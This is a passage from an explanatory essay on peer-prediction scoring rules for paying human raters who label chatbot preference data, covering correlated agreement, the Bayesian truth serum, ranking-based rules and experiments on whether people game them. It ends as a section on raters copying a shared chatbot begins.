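Another way to cheat pays better. If all raters say "harmless" every time, their forecasts are confident and always correct, and each rater earns 0.91 per task. Honest raters average 0.63. No rater can earn more by answering differently while the others say "harmless", so this is an equilibrium, and players in one laboratory game drifted towards equilibria of this kind.

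When raters are scored on a single task, it is hard to stop uninformative answers from paying more than honest ones. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings about two raters who do one task with two possible answers. If a scoring rule asks only for those answers and makes honesty an equilibrium, it also has an equilibrium that reveals nothing and pays more. With larger groups of raters, Kong and colleagues make honesty pay better than any other equilibrium by choosing the scoring formula carefully and modifying the method slightly. But the buyer still has to know the prior. Kong and colleagues also often assume that one answer is more common than the other, which isn't true of a preference comparison when the buyer shuffles which response appears as A.

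### Asking raters what others will say

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) scores raters using only the raters' answers. Each rater gives a judgement and predicts what share of the other raters will give each answer. The buyer scores the prediction against the actual shares. The judgement scores higher if it is more common than the raters collectively predicted.

If an answer in the same example is harmful, about 80% of careful raters will judge it harmful and forecast that 38% of the others will agree. The remaining 20% will judge it harmless and forecast that 22% of the others will say "harmful". The average forecast is about 35%, well below the actual 80%, so "harmful" is surprisingly common and earns a positive score. If the answer is harmless, about 20% of raters say "harmful" and the average forecast is 25%, so "harmless" is surprisingly common. (Prelec's formula averages the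 forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which changes these figures only slightly.) The correct judgment scores higher in both cases, and the buyer doesn't need to know any of these numbers in advance.

The truth serum asks raters an extra question on every task, which is to predict how others will answer. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that this would work well in practice, because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities. It also needs many raters. Lehmann gives the example of a forecast that one person in 16 will say yes, which takes at least 16 answers to check. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset had only three to five raters per comparison. Later versions of the truth serum work with two or three people but have more complicated rules. According to Kong and colleagues, the original proof assumes an infinite number of raters and shows only that no other equilibrium earns a higher expected score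 for the judgement than honesty does, so others may tie with it.

### Using several tasks at once

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a simpler solution in 2013 that compares answers across more than one task. Two raters may give the same answer to a task because they both worked carefully or because they both favour that answer. Careful work can't explain a match between one rater's answer to one task and the other's answer to a different task. So the buyer pays for matches on the same task and deducts for matches across different tasks.

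*Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) gives a rater one point for matching another rater on a shared task, minus an estimate of how often the two would match by chance. The buyer estimates this from other tasks, using a separate set for each rater. Suppose one rater answered A on 70% of their set and the other on 60% of theirs. Their chance of matching is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so a match on the shared task earns 0.46 points and a mismatch loses 0.54.

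A rater who always gives the same answer is as likely to match another rater's answer on a different task as on the same task, so that rater's expected score is zero. The table compares expected payments in the harmfulness example, before subtracting the cost of effort.

| What the raters do | Output agreement | 2005 method with Brier rule | Dasgupta and Ghosh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work carefully and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
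| A rater always says "harmless" while the other works carefully (payment to the first) | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Both always say "harmless" | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0 |

The Dasgupta and Ghosh rule is the only one under which two careful raters earn more than two who always say "harmless". The absolute amounts matter less, because the buyer can multiply all payments by a constant or add a fixed fee.

In the running example of preference comparisons, A and B are equally likely to be the better answer. Two careful raters match 68% of the time on the same comparison and 50% of the time when their answers come from different comparisons, so the expected score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. A rater who flips a coin or always picks A matches a careful rater half the time in both cases, so their expected score is zero.

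### Correlated agreement

The Dasgupta and Ghosh rule handles questions with two possible answers. Raters often have more than two, as on HelpSteer3's six-step scale, and Shnayder and colleagues designed correlated agreement (CA) to cover them. It depends on a table called the delta matrix, which has one entry for each pair of judgements, i for one rater and j for the other:

Δ(i, j) = P(first rater judges i and second judges j) − P(first judges i) × P(second judges j)

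The first term is how often the pair of judgements occurs on the same task, and the second is how often it would occur if the two raters' judgements were independent. A positive entry means the two judgements occur together more often than chance would predict. In the running example, careful raters both choose A on 34% of comparisons, both choose B on 34%, and disagree in each of the two possible ways on 16%. By chance, each combination would occur on 25%.

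| | Second rater judges A | Second rater judges B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater judges A | 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 |
| First rater judges B | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 | 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 |

Under the sign rule, a pair of answers is a match (1) if its entry in the delta matrix is positive and a mismatch (0) otherwise. The buyer then scores two raters as follows:

1. Give the raters at least three tasks between them, with at least one in common.
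2. Once the answers are in, pick a shared task at random as the bonus task. Pick one other task from each rater as penalty tasks, making sure these two are different.
3. Use the sign rule to see whether the two answers on the bonus task match. Do the same for the first rater's answer on one penalty task and the second rater's answer on the other.
4. Pay each rater the bonus result minus the penalty result, which comes to 1, 0 or −1.

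Raters mustn't know which tasks will be which, or they could work on the bonus tasks and give varied answers on the rest.

If both raters are honest, the expected score is the sum of all the positive entries in the delta matrix. Since the entries add up to zero, this is also half the sum of their absolute values. In the running example, four entries have an absolute value of 0.09, so the expected score is half of 0.36, or 0.18, as before. With two answers and positively correlated judgements, CA is the same as the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule.

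The difference appears when raters have three or more options. Suppose they grade an answer's helpfulness as poor, fair or good, and the delta matrix (with made-up numbers) looks like this.

| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.0775 | 0.015 | −0.0925 |
| Fair | 0.015 | 0.03 | −0.045 |
| Good | −0.0925 | −0.045 | 0.1375 |

A rule that rewards only exact matches would give honest raters a score of 0.245, the sum of the diagonal. But one rater's "poor" also coincides with the other's "fair" more often than chance would predict. If both raters agree to say "poor" whenever they think "fair", those pairs become matches and their score rises to 0.275, while the buyer loses a distinction it wanted.

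CA removes the temptation by counting "poor" and "fair" as a match. Honest raters then earn 0.275, and no other strategy earns more. The problem is common. Shnayder and colleagues looked at 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given one another's work, on 104 questions. Paying for exact matches is safe only if, when one grader gives a particular grade, a second grader becomes less likely to give each of the other grades. This held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

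### What "informed truthful" guarantees

Shnayder and colleagues prove that CA is "informed truthful", meaning that no combination of strategies has a higher expected score than both raters judging carefully and reporting honestly. If either rater answers without regard to the task, the expected score is strictly lower.

Whatever the raters do, their expected score is a weighted sum of the delta matrix's entries, with each weight between 0 and 1. Honest reporting gives every positive entry a weight of 1 and every negative entry a weight of 0, so no other strategy can score higher. A rater who always gives the same answer gives all the entries in each column the same weight. Each column adds up to zero, so the expected score is zero whatever the other rater does. The same is true of a rater who answers at random, because that is a mix of constant answers.

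Some other strategies can tie with honesty. If both raters swap A and B throughout, they score exactly as much as honest raters, although they gain nothing by doing so. In the helpfulness example, CA gives the same score whether or not raters distinguish "poor" from "fair", since it treats those grades alike. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for avoiding this second kind of tie: if no two rows and no two columns of the sign table are identical, an honest rater with an honest partner scores strictly higher than one who misreports. For about half of the online-course questions, CA would not treat any two grades alike.

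A positive expected score isn't enough to make careful work worthwhile, because the work takes effort. If a careful comparison costs a rater the equivalent of 50 cents in effort, the buyer must pay more than $2.78 per point (0.50/0.18). A rater who works carefully on half the comparisons and tosses a coin for the rest halves both the expected score and the effort. At this rate of pay, and with careful partners, that rater gains less than by doing every comparison carefully.

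The score is also noisy. On a single comparison, an honest rater in the running example has a 34% chance of scoring 1 and a 16% chance of scoring −1. Over 100 comparisons, the honest rater's average would typically fall within about 0.07 of 0.18, and a coin-flipper's within about 0.07 of zero. A buyer can reduce the noise by averaging over many penalty pairs, but would also need to pay a fixed fee so that an unlucky rater doesn't end up owing money.

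Everyone shirking is still an equilibrium. If all the other raters toss coins, a rater who works carefully has only random answers to match and earns zero for the effort. CA guarantees that raters are worse off when everyone shirks than when everyone works carefully, provided the payments are large enough to make up for the effort. They may still all shirk if they expect each other to.

The buyer needs to know much less than under the 2005 method, because only the signs of the entries matter. For a choice between A and B, the method works if careful raters agree more often than they would by chance. Raters can differ in skill, as long as every pair of them has the same pattern of signs. With more than two possible answers, the buyer can estimate the signs from the reports, using half of the tasks to build the sign table for the other half. Raters gain nothing by manipulating the table, because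 the correct table already pays them the most. The estimate requires many tasks, and the number grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

### The link to information

CA pays raters according to how much their answers reveal about each other. Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck showed in 2016 that many peer prediction rules similarly score raters by a version of mutual information, which measures how much one rater's answer reduces uncertainty about the other's. In the running example, standard mutual information is about 0.1 bits per comparison, a tenth of what it would be if the two raters always agreed. CA instead uses half the sum of the gaps between how often each pair of answers occurs and how often it would occur by chance. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) presents both approaches as extensions of the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule to more than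 two answers.

Once a rater has formed a judgement, merging grades or answering at random some of the time can't add information about what another rater thinks, so neither can raise a score based on mutual information. A measure that such changes can never increase is called "information monotone". A score based on one is highest, on average, when raters report their careful judgements unchanged. This assumes that the rater starts with the careful judgement and has nothing else to draw on.

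### Are preference comparisons interchangeable?

CA relies on comparing answers across tasks, so Shnayder and colleagues assume that the tasks look alike before anyone works on them. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) object in *Carrot and Stick* that preference comparisons don't meet this condition. If most people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and answer 2 to answer 3, they will probably also prefer answer 1 to answer 3. The three comparisons aren't independent draws from one distribution, so the proof for CA no longer applies.

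This is a real problem when raters compare many answers to the same prompt, as they did for InstructGPT. If the buyer instead takes each pair of answers from a different prompt and shuffles the sides, each side is equally likely to be preferred before anyone sees the answers, and knowing the result of one comparison is little help in predicting the next. Careful raters' choices on different tasks should then still match 50% of the time, and the raters should score above zero wherever they agree on the same task more often than that.

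Comparisons differ in difficulty, and raters can often see which ones are hard. With the 50% agreement expected by chance subtracted, the researchers who compared summaries would have scored about 0.30 on the easiest pairs (80% agreement) and 0.15 on the hardest (65%). Careful work therefore earns a rater the least on close calls, which probably take the longest. If the buyer sets pay to cover the effort of an average comparison, a rater may do best by working on the easy ones and guessing on the rest.

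CA can penalize honest raters when tasks differ in more than difficulty. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three dissimilar yes-or-no questions, in which two honest raters have a negative expected score whichever question is the bonus task. A rater who always says no, paired with an honest one, averages about 0.15. The example is somewhat artificial, because on one of the questions a yes from one rater makes a yes from the other less likely, but it shows that the guarantee can fail completely.

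To fix this, Mandal and colleagues calculate a separate delta matrix for each task, subtracting the matches one would expect on the particular penalty tasks that might be drawn. The buyer then has to know the distribution of answers to each task, or at least each type of task. Mandal and colleagues had such data for questions about places on a maps platform, such as whether a restaurant is noisy, because many users had answered the same types of question. A buyer with three to five ratings per comparison would have to group comparisons into types and hope that each group's comparisons are similar enough.

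### When tastes differ

Differences between raters can be as damaging as differences between tasks. Suppose 30% of raters always want the opposite of what the other 70% want (perhaps they like short answers and the majority like long ones), and each rater identifies the answer that suits their own taste 80% of the time. Two raters with the same taste agree on 68% of comparisons, and two with opposite tastes agree on 32%. A careful, honest rater from the minority will match a randomly chosen partner 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.32 = 42.8% of the time. Subtracting the 50% expected by chance leaves an expected score of −0.07.

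That rater would score better by tossing a coin, and better still by reporting the opposite of what they think. This may not seem a great loss if the buyer wants only the majority's taste. But if raters are there to represent the public, the third role Coyne described, the rule would pay them to hide their disagreement.

Milder disagreement is less of a problem. If tastes vary from one comparison to the next, and no rater is consistently in the minority, honest raters still agree more often than they would by chance. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair, raters agree 58% of the time and the score is 0.08. But a rater who prefers B and knows that most people prefer A would still earn more by saying A. The theory rules this out by assuming that raters can guess other people's tastes only from their own judgement of the pair.

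### Three answers and three raters

Chen, Feng and Yu propose a rule that uses the connections between comparisons. It needs three answers (X, Y and Z) to the same prompt and three raters who each compare one pair. The first rater compares X with Y, the second compares Z with Y, and the third compares Z with X.

Suppose the first rater prefers X to Y. This suggests that Y is weak, so Z will probably beat it. It also suggests that X is strong, so Z will probably lose to it. If the first rater prefers Y to X, both predictions reverse. The buyer therefore treats "X beats Y" and "Z beats Y" as matching answers and pays the first rater a bonus when they occur together. "X beats Y" and "Z beats X" also count as matching, but that match brings a penalty. The payment is

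(1 if the first and second raters match, otherwise 0) − (1 if the first and third raters match, otherwise 0)

(Chen and colleagues use payments twice this size.)

In the running example, suppose the three answers are equally likely to be in any order of quality, and a careful rater gets each pair right 80% of the time. Under this method, the first rater will match the second 56% of the time and the third 44% of the time, for an expected score of 0.12. This is less than the 0.18 from CA, because a judgement about X and Y is only indirect evidence about Z. If all three raters always choose whichever answer comes first in their pair, they get both the bonus and the penalty every time and score zero.

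The rule depends on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people prefer X to Y and Y to Z, each more than half the time, they prefer X to Z at least as often as they prefer either X to Y or Y to Z. This condition holds in the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that turns gaps between reward scores into choice probabilities, so a buyer who trains a standard reward model already makes this kind of assumption. Chen, Feng and Yu also assume that all the answers look equally promising before anyone reads them, and that it doesn't matter which rater judges which pair.

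Under these assumptions, honesty is a strict equilibrium. It also pays more than any other equilibrium in which all the raters use the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses their answers, which pays the same. The theorem doesn't rule out a better-paying arrangement in which raters use different strategies, though Chen, Feng and Yu think this is unlikely because the raters would have to coordinate.

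No two raters have to judge the same pair, so a buyer can spread ratings widely. But each comparison of two answers also requires comparing both with a third, which in the worst case multiplies the number of comparisons by six. InstructGPT's raters ranked at least four answers to each prompt, so their rankings already included these extra comparisons. For a dataset with two answers per prompt, the buyer would have to generate a third and pay people to compare it with the other two.

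Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. Over 75% of people would have received a positive average payment based on their real rankings, compared with about half when random choices replaced the rankings. To keep tastes alike, Chen, Feng and Yu selected people of the same sex and similar age, mostly from the same parts of Japan, though they report that the rule also held up in less uniform groups. None of these people were earning money under the rule, so the study tested whether real preferences fit the assumptions well enough, not whether the rule changes behaviour. Chen, Feng and Yu expect the rule to fail when tastes are polarised. For example, an early adopter of gadgets might gain by misreporting if the two other raters are late adopters who want the opposite.

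### Simple agreement returns for rankings

Two years after the three-answer rule, the same three researchers and Grant Schoenebeck returned to paying for agreement in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Each rater ranks several items. For every pair, a rater gains a point if another rater put the two items in the same order and loses a point if not.

This sounds like output agreement, which failed badly in the harmfulness example because "harmless" was the more common answer, so a rater who saw harm expected to be outvoted. In a ranking, the items look equally good before anyone reads them, so neither order is more common in advance. A rater who finds X better than Y then has reason to think that another rater will probably agree. In the running example, a careful rater matches another careful rater 68% of the time, and one who picks at random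 matches 50% of the time. A match earns a point and a mismatch loses one, so careful work earns 0.36 points per pair on average (0.68 − 0.32) and random ranking earns zero. If a mismatch scores 0 instead, careful work earns 0.18 more than random ranking, the same gain as under CA but without penalty tasks.

The proof assumes that each rater's impressions are "stochastically order consistent", which means that if a set of impressions puts two items in the right order, swapping the impressions of those two items must produce a less likely set. This holds in several standard models of ranking, including ones in which each rater sees every item's true quality plus bell-shaped noise. Unlike the three-answer rule, this rule allows some raters to be more accurate than others, but it needs at least two raters to judge each pair.

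In return, the guarantee covers more than average pay. If the other raters are honest, an honest rater is at least as likely to reach any target score as one who misreports. This matters for contractors who keep their place only if they score above some threshold, because they care more about reaching the threshold than about their average. CA's guarantee doesn't cover them. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* had already achieved the stronger guarantee for tasks with a fixed set of possible answers.

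Raters could still defeat the rule by all submitting the same fixed ranking, such as the order of the items on the screen. They would then agree on every pair and earn the maximum. Chen and colleagues recommend that the buyer show the items to each rater in a different random order and, for chatbot answers, rephrase them. If raters can't refer to the items by position or label, no combination of strategies earns more than honest reporting, and the only one that earns as much is for all the raters to reverse every ranking. They don't discuss a drawback of rephrasing, which is that the wording may be part of what the buyer wants people to judge.

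They also ran their rule on the sushi data, using random groups of 25 people. Real rankings generally earned more than random ones, though not at every point of the payment distribution. One person's average payment fell as the researchers made more random swaps in that person's ranking. In simulations, they measured how fast expected pay drops as a rater gets less accurate, relative to how much pay varies by luck. Their rule did better on this measure than the alternatives they tried, so a buyer using it would need fewer items to tell good raters from poor ones.

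### The assumptions these rules share

All of these rules assume that raters care about their pay and have no stake in the result. The theory doesn't cover a rater who wants the chatbot to favour a particular political view, or who sabotages the work out of resentment. The proofs cover raters who agree on a general strategy in advance, but not raters who share their answers to individual tasks, for instance in a group chat.

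The theory also oversimplifies effort. In Shnayder and colleagues' model, a rater either makes an effort and forms a judgement, or makes no effort and learns nothing. Chen, Feng and Yu leave effort out of their main model, and say that allowing more than two levels of effort would need further assumptions. Real raters can skim both answers, read one properly and glance at the other, or lose concentration later in the day.

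Every rule also requires raters to have enough in common for one person's careful judgement to predict another's, and either the tasks or the items must look alike before rating begins. A buyer can help meet these conditions by shuffling which side each response appears on, grouping similar prompts and matching raters with similar tastes, though the matching requires knowing a good deal about the raters.

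The most important assumption is that each rater's only information about a task is the judgement the buyer is paying for. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Students grading essays could go by length, and people labelling images could go by the colour of the top-left pixel. Such features take little effort to observe, and two raters who use the same one will agree almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues say these "cheap signals" also limit the ordinal rule, and give the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions. Shuffling the order doesn't help, because the institution stays attached to the paper.

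Shnayder and colleagues give a condition under which CA remains safe. The test compares the things raters could base their answers on by calculating a delta matrix for each and adding up its positive entries. If careful judgement gives the largest total, raters can't raise their expected score by switching to something else. Essay length might give a larger or smaller total than careful judgement, depending on how consistent careful graders are. The condition fails in the running example, where careful judgement gives 0.18 and an AI label that every rater can copy gives 0.50.

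## Do real people respond to these scores as the theory says?

The proofs behind peer prediction show which behaviour earns the most on average, but they assume that raters will find it. Experiments with paid participants suggest that people respond to these scores, but not always as intended. A simple rule made people work harder in one experiment, while in another, peer prediction made them much less honest than flat pay did. Many of the other favourable results come from studies in which participants were promised that honesty would pay, without being told how.

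### A game in which honesty took no effort

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested rules of the kind that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had proposed. It recruited 1,988 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk to play trick-or-treating children. Each house gave out a mix of gummy bears and M&M's, either 80% gummy bears or 70% M&M's, and the players didn't know which. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown what it was. The clown couldn't check, and paid each player according to what the others in the group claimed. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of earlier claims.

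Under the first payment rule, an honest group averaged $0.91 per player per round, while a group that always claimed M&M's earned $1.50. Each player's bonus was their average over all the rounds. The share of groups in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end, and only about 5% of groups ended up honest. The second rule paid $1.50 for agreeing on either sweet, which Gao and colleagues hoped would make it harder for players to settle on one. But 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet, and players said afterwards that they had done so deliberately.

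The next two rules removed the reward for unanimous claims. Under one, a player in a unanimous group could earn more by switching. Under the other, unanimous groups earned 15 cents a round and honest groups averaged 50 cents. Unanimity almost disappeared, but no group settled on honesty under either rule, and only 20% and 16% of players, respectively, were honest throughout. For comparison, other participants played alone and earned 90 cents a round regardless of what they claimed. Two thirds of them told the truth for the whole game.

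The game favoured flat pay, which weakens this result as evidence against peer prediction. Players only had to report a sweet they had already seen, so honesty took no effort. Flat pay gives people no reason to lie, but raters also need a reason to read two long chatbot answers, which it doesn't provide. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where honest reporting takes much more effort than gaming the rule. Nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium, and the instructions stressed that they could claim either sweet. The peer-prediction players also played repeatedly with the same few people, which made coordination easier. The flat-pay participants played alone, so pay wasn't the only difference between the groups.

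Under all four of the experiment's payment rules, players could earn more on average by coordinating on uninformative reports than by being honest. Even under the rule that punished unanimity, three players claiming M&M's and one claiming gummy bears would average $1.15, compared with 50 cents for an honest group. (This wasn't an equilibrium, because the player claiming gummy bears would earn only 10 cents.) The experiment therefore didn't test the strongest rules, such as correlated agreement, which remove this incentive. But when players couldn't find an easy way to coordinate, most didn't report honestly instead. Under the third rule, more than half chose almost at random.

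### Promising people that honesty pays

Experiments on Prelec's Bayesian truth serum have had better results, but researchers typically tell participants that they will earn most by answering truthfully, without explaining how the scoring works. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it reliably makes answers more accurate. This is evidence that the promise of higher earnings works, and the scoring method itself may hardly matter.

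The best-known example is a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists at American universities about whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. The researchers told one group that the size of a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the serum. In that group, 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the others. Admissions of falsifying data were also higher, at 1.7% compared with 0.6%, but this could be chance, and admissions of several more acceptable practices differed little between the groups. Lehmann criticizes the design because the serum rewards honesty only if everyone else is honest, but the survey also asked people to estimate how many of those who had engaged in a practice would deny it.

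In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) studied a task closer to feedback work. They hired people through an online labour market to analyse content, and compared a range of social and financial incentives. According to Lehmann, workers promised a reward for truthfulness were more accurate than those paid by a proper scoring rule. The workers had material to examine, so some of the improvement may have come from extra effort, but we can't tell from accuracy alone.

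Other experiments tested only honesty. Frank and colleagues asked people to flip coins and paid them extra for reporting heads. The promise reduced the resulting bias, and showing people their scores as they went along added little. Barrage and Lee asked students to vote on donating to a public good. Support was 81% when the vote was hypothetical, but only 40% when real money was at stake. The promise lowered hypothetical support to 66%, removing part of the exaggeration.

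Weaver and Prelec provide some evidence that the score itself can work. They asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. In one experiment, they made no promise and just showed participants their score after each question. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on, which suggests people can learn from a score without understanding the formula.

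A buyer of feedback labels could make the same promise, but it would be true only if the other raters were honest and the theory's other assumptions held. Lehmann worries that people will stop believing such promises if researchers overuse them. Contractors who rate for months have far more chances than survey participants to notice that a careless colleague earns just as much.

### Paying people to find something out

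To test effort, an experiment has to make people work for information. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) did this in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* with 210 American students on Prolific. Each student saw ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls and guessed which box in each pair the researchers had selected. They could guess straight away, or first count the zeros in a grid of digits to see one ball drawn from the selected box.

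One group got a flat £3.25. A second group gained 20p for each correct guess and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third group's pay depended on their peers. Each box had a number beside it, and a student who picked a box gained or lost, in pence, the difference between that number and the percentage of the others who picked it. If 82% chose a box marked 60, they each gained 22p, and the rest, who chose the box marked 40, each lost 22p. The numbers came from the mix of balls in the two boxes, so students could do well by working out which box was more popular than they would have expected without seeing a ball.

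Students under this rule were about 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting than students on flat pay (95% confidence interval 5 to 27). Pay for correct guesses raised the rate by 23 points. Scoring students against their peers therefore produced roughly two thirds of the extra effort that scoring them against an answer key did. The researchers explained the payments in full, without hinting that honesty was the best strategy.

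Students who had seen a ball usually picked the box it indicated, even on flat pay. Gao and colleagues' players were also honest on flat pay. Many people will report information they already have without extra pay, so a buyer may need the score mainly to get them to gather it.

The experiment lasted about nine minutes, and students who skipped the counting could only guess, with no chatbot to give them a plausible answer. The experiment therefore shows that peer comparison can make people work rather than guess, but it doesn't show that they will still do the work when they could copy a chatbot's answer.

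Baillon and colleagues also ran a study in which answers depended on both memory and honesty. They asked students in the UK whether they had been in situations that broke Covid guidance, such as sharing a lift. A "true" answer paid more if the share of people answering "true" rose above the previous week's figure, which was shown on the screen. Over two weeks with 642 participants, students under this rule were about 8 to 11 percentage points more likely than those on flat pay to report at least one such situation. Showing the previous week's figure without tying pay to it had no clear effect. But nobody knows which answers were accurate, and a student who expected the share of "true" answers to rise could earn more by answering "true", whatever they had done.

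Other evidence on effort comes from forecasting. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to make ten forecasts. They told one group that it would earn most by predicting what a team of proven forecasters would say. This group was significantly more accurate than people on flat pay and about as accurate as people whose pay depended on what actually happened. It also took as long and consulted as many sources as the people paid on outcomes. However, participants may have treated the team's forecasts as a close substitute for the truth, and they would be less likely to treat another anonymous rater's answers that way.

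The peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on a rare answer, has also had some success. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Jurca and colleagues, 2014) tested it on biases that many workers share, which a buyer can't remove by collecting more answers. The paper reports that it corrected the biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%, but that best case doesn't tell a buyer what to expect on an ordinary task. *Incentives for effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) tested a version designed to reward effort. Lehmann reports that they used it for peer grading in a real class, where it brought a small but significant improvement in data quality. A 2023 study of self-reports from online workers had a similar result.

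We can learn less from the one experiment in Lehmann's review that used a form of correlated agreement. In 2020, Mandal and colleagues combined it with payment for accuracy in a forecasting task. They compared participants' answers with averages from an earlier forecasting tournament, so the participants weren't really playing against one another. Every group's average error was also worse than a random guesser's, so there is no sign that anyone had useful information to report.

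### Explaining the rule can backfire

Gao and colleagues could fit all the payments for their simplest rules in a four-cell table, and 79% of the people who attempted their quiz eventually passed. Correlated agreement is harder to explain because a rater would have to understand why the buyer subtracts agreement between answers to different comparisons, and perhaps why "poor" and "fair" count as a match.

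Even simple rules can confuse people. Lehmann notes that the peer bets lowered participants' self-reported understanding in the Covid study. In a separate 2025 experiment, a very similar betting rule did not change how truthful people were compared with flat pay. Participants may not have understood the rule, but Lehmann thinks more research is needed to explain why two such similar rules had different results.

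Understanding the payments can also make people less truthful. The players in the Halloween game understood them well enough to exploit them. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) found that information about incentives can itself limit truth-telling. Explaining the rule therefore risks teaching raters to game it, but a buyer who keeps it secret has to rely on trust or on raters learning from their scores.

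People don't always learn the right lesson from their scores. Lehmann describes a study of energy prices in which the Bayesian truth serum gave high scores to experts who forecast that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25%, and to those who forecast a rise of 51% or more. Experts who chose the range in between got a negative score. A forecaster trying to learn from those scores would have had good reason to ignore them.

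### A fair average can still rank people badly

Raters are also likely to learn slowly if their scores depend heavily on luck. In the running example, if the buyer uses correlated agreement with one pair of penalty tasks per comparison, a careful rater will outscore a coin-flipper about 72% of the time after 10 comparisons, 90% after 50 and 97% after 100. A buyer who drops low scorers after the first 10 comparisons will lose many careful raters.

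Telling good raters from fairly good ones takes much longer. Suppose one rater is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and both have partners who are right 80% of the time. Their expected scores are 0.18 and 0.12. After 100 comparisons, the better rater will have the higher score only about 73% of the time, or about 81% if the buyer averages over all the available penalty tasks.

A rater's score also depends on luck in who they are paired with. A careful rater whose partner answers at random can expect no higher a score than a rater who makes no effort. Averaging over several partners helps, but the buyer then has to pay for more ratings of each comparison.

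In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) argue that designers should care about measurement integrity as well as strategic reporting. Measurement integrity is related to whether the rewards raters actually receive are fair, including the effects of luck. A scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy on average and still rank individual raters wrongly. Burrell and Schoenebeck therefore test rules on both properties, using simulated raters and real data.

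In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several scoring rules using three million assessments that students on edX courses had given one another. Scores varied less under correlated agreement than under the other rules. The students weren't paid under any of these rules, so the study doesn't test whether the scores change behaviour.

### Bonuses reward gambling

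Noise causes a different problem when a buyer pays only for high scores. Most of the proofs concern average scores, so they apply when each extra point is worth the same amount to the rater. That isn't the case when a buyer pays a bonus for reaching a target, drops the lowest scorers, or pays the top third, as Frank and colleagues did in the coin-flipping study. Lehmann says most of the experiments paid bonuses of this kind, so they didn't offer the incentives the theory describes.

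The harmfulness example shows how a bonus can reward a bad strategy. Under the peer truth serum with fixed prices, the top payment is $3.85, for a match on "harmful". A careful rater gets it about 10% of the time. A rater who always says "harmful" earns less on average but gets the top payment about 26% of the time. If the buyer pays a bonus only for tasks that score above $3, the careless rater gets the bonus more often.

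Correlated agreement has the same weakness, on a smaller scale. Suppose two raters in the running example share two comparisons, and each comparison serves as the penalty task for the other. A careful rater with a careful partner gets the highest possible score about 23% of the time. A rater who reads nothing and answers A to one and B to the other gets it 25% of the time. With four comparisons, the careful rater gets it more often, but a prize for the top score would still reward guessing in small batches.

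The ordinal rule for rankings avoids this problem because its guarantee covers the chance of reaching any target score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* shows how a buyer can use a lottery to extend that guarantee to other rules, including correlated agreement. The buyer rescales each rater's score to between 0 and 1 and uses it as the rater's chance of winning a fixed prize. Because the prize is fixed, every rater wants the highest chance of winning it, which means the highest average score.

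But the lottery discards most of the information in the score. In the running example, a careful rater has about a 59% chance of winning and a coin-flipper has 50%, however many comparisons they do. The buyer can recover some of the information by dividing the comparisons into small groups, holding a lottery for each group and averaging the results.

The paper also proposes a rule called enforced agreement. The buyer fixes in advance how many times each answer should appear, for example 50 A's and 50 B's in 100 comparisons. If a rater chooses A 60 times, the buyer changes ten of those A's to B's at random, and then pays for simple agreement with another rater. Raters no longer profit from always choosing A, because the buyer will change half of those answers to B's. An even split suits preference comparisons with shuffled sides.

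The table shows how often each method would rank a careful rater above a coin-flipper after 100 comparisons in the running example.

| Scoring method | Careful rater ranks higher (ties count as half) | Honesty gives the best chance of reaching any target |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated agreement, one penalty pair per comparison | 97% | Not guaranteed |
| Correlated agreement, one lottery | 55% | Yes |
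| Correlated agreement, 50 lotteries of two comparisons each | 82% | Yes |
| Enforced agreement | about 99% | Yes |

Enforced agreement keeps this guarantee only when there are two possible answers and careful raters agree more often than chance. For a scale with more steps, such as HelpSteer3's, the paper's best-performing option is the peer truth serum with lotteries on small groups of tasks. This method instead assumes that a rater is most likely to give a particular answer when another rater has given the same one.

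## Why do the guarantees break when every rater can consult the same model?

The coin-flippers in the last section scored badly because random answers match a careful rater's only by luck. Correlated agreement (CA) also gives nothing to raters who always pick A. But raters who copy the same chatbot all submit the same label for each comparison, and that label changes from one comparison to the next, so the scoring formula rates their work as excellent.

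### What copying earns

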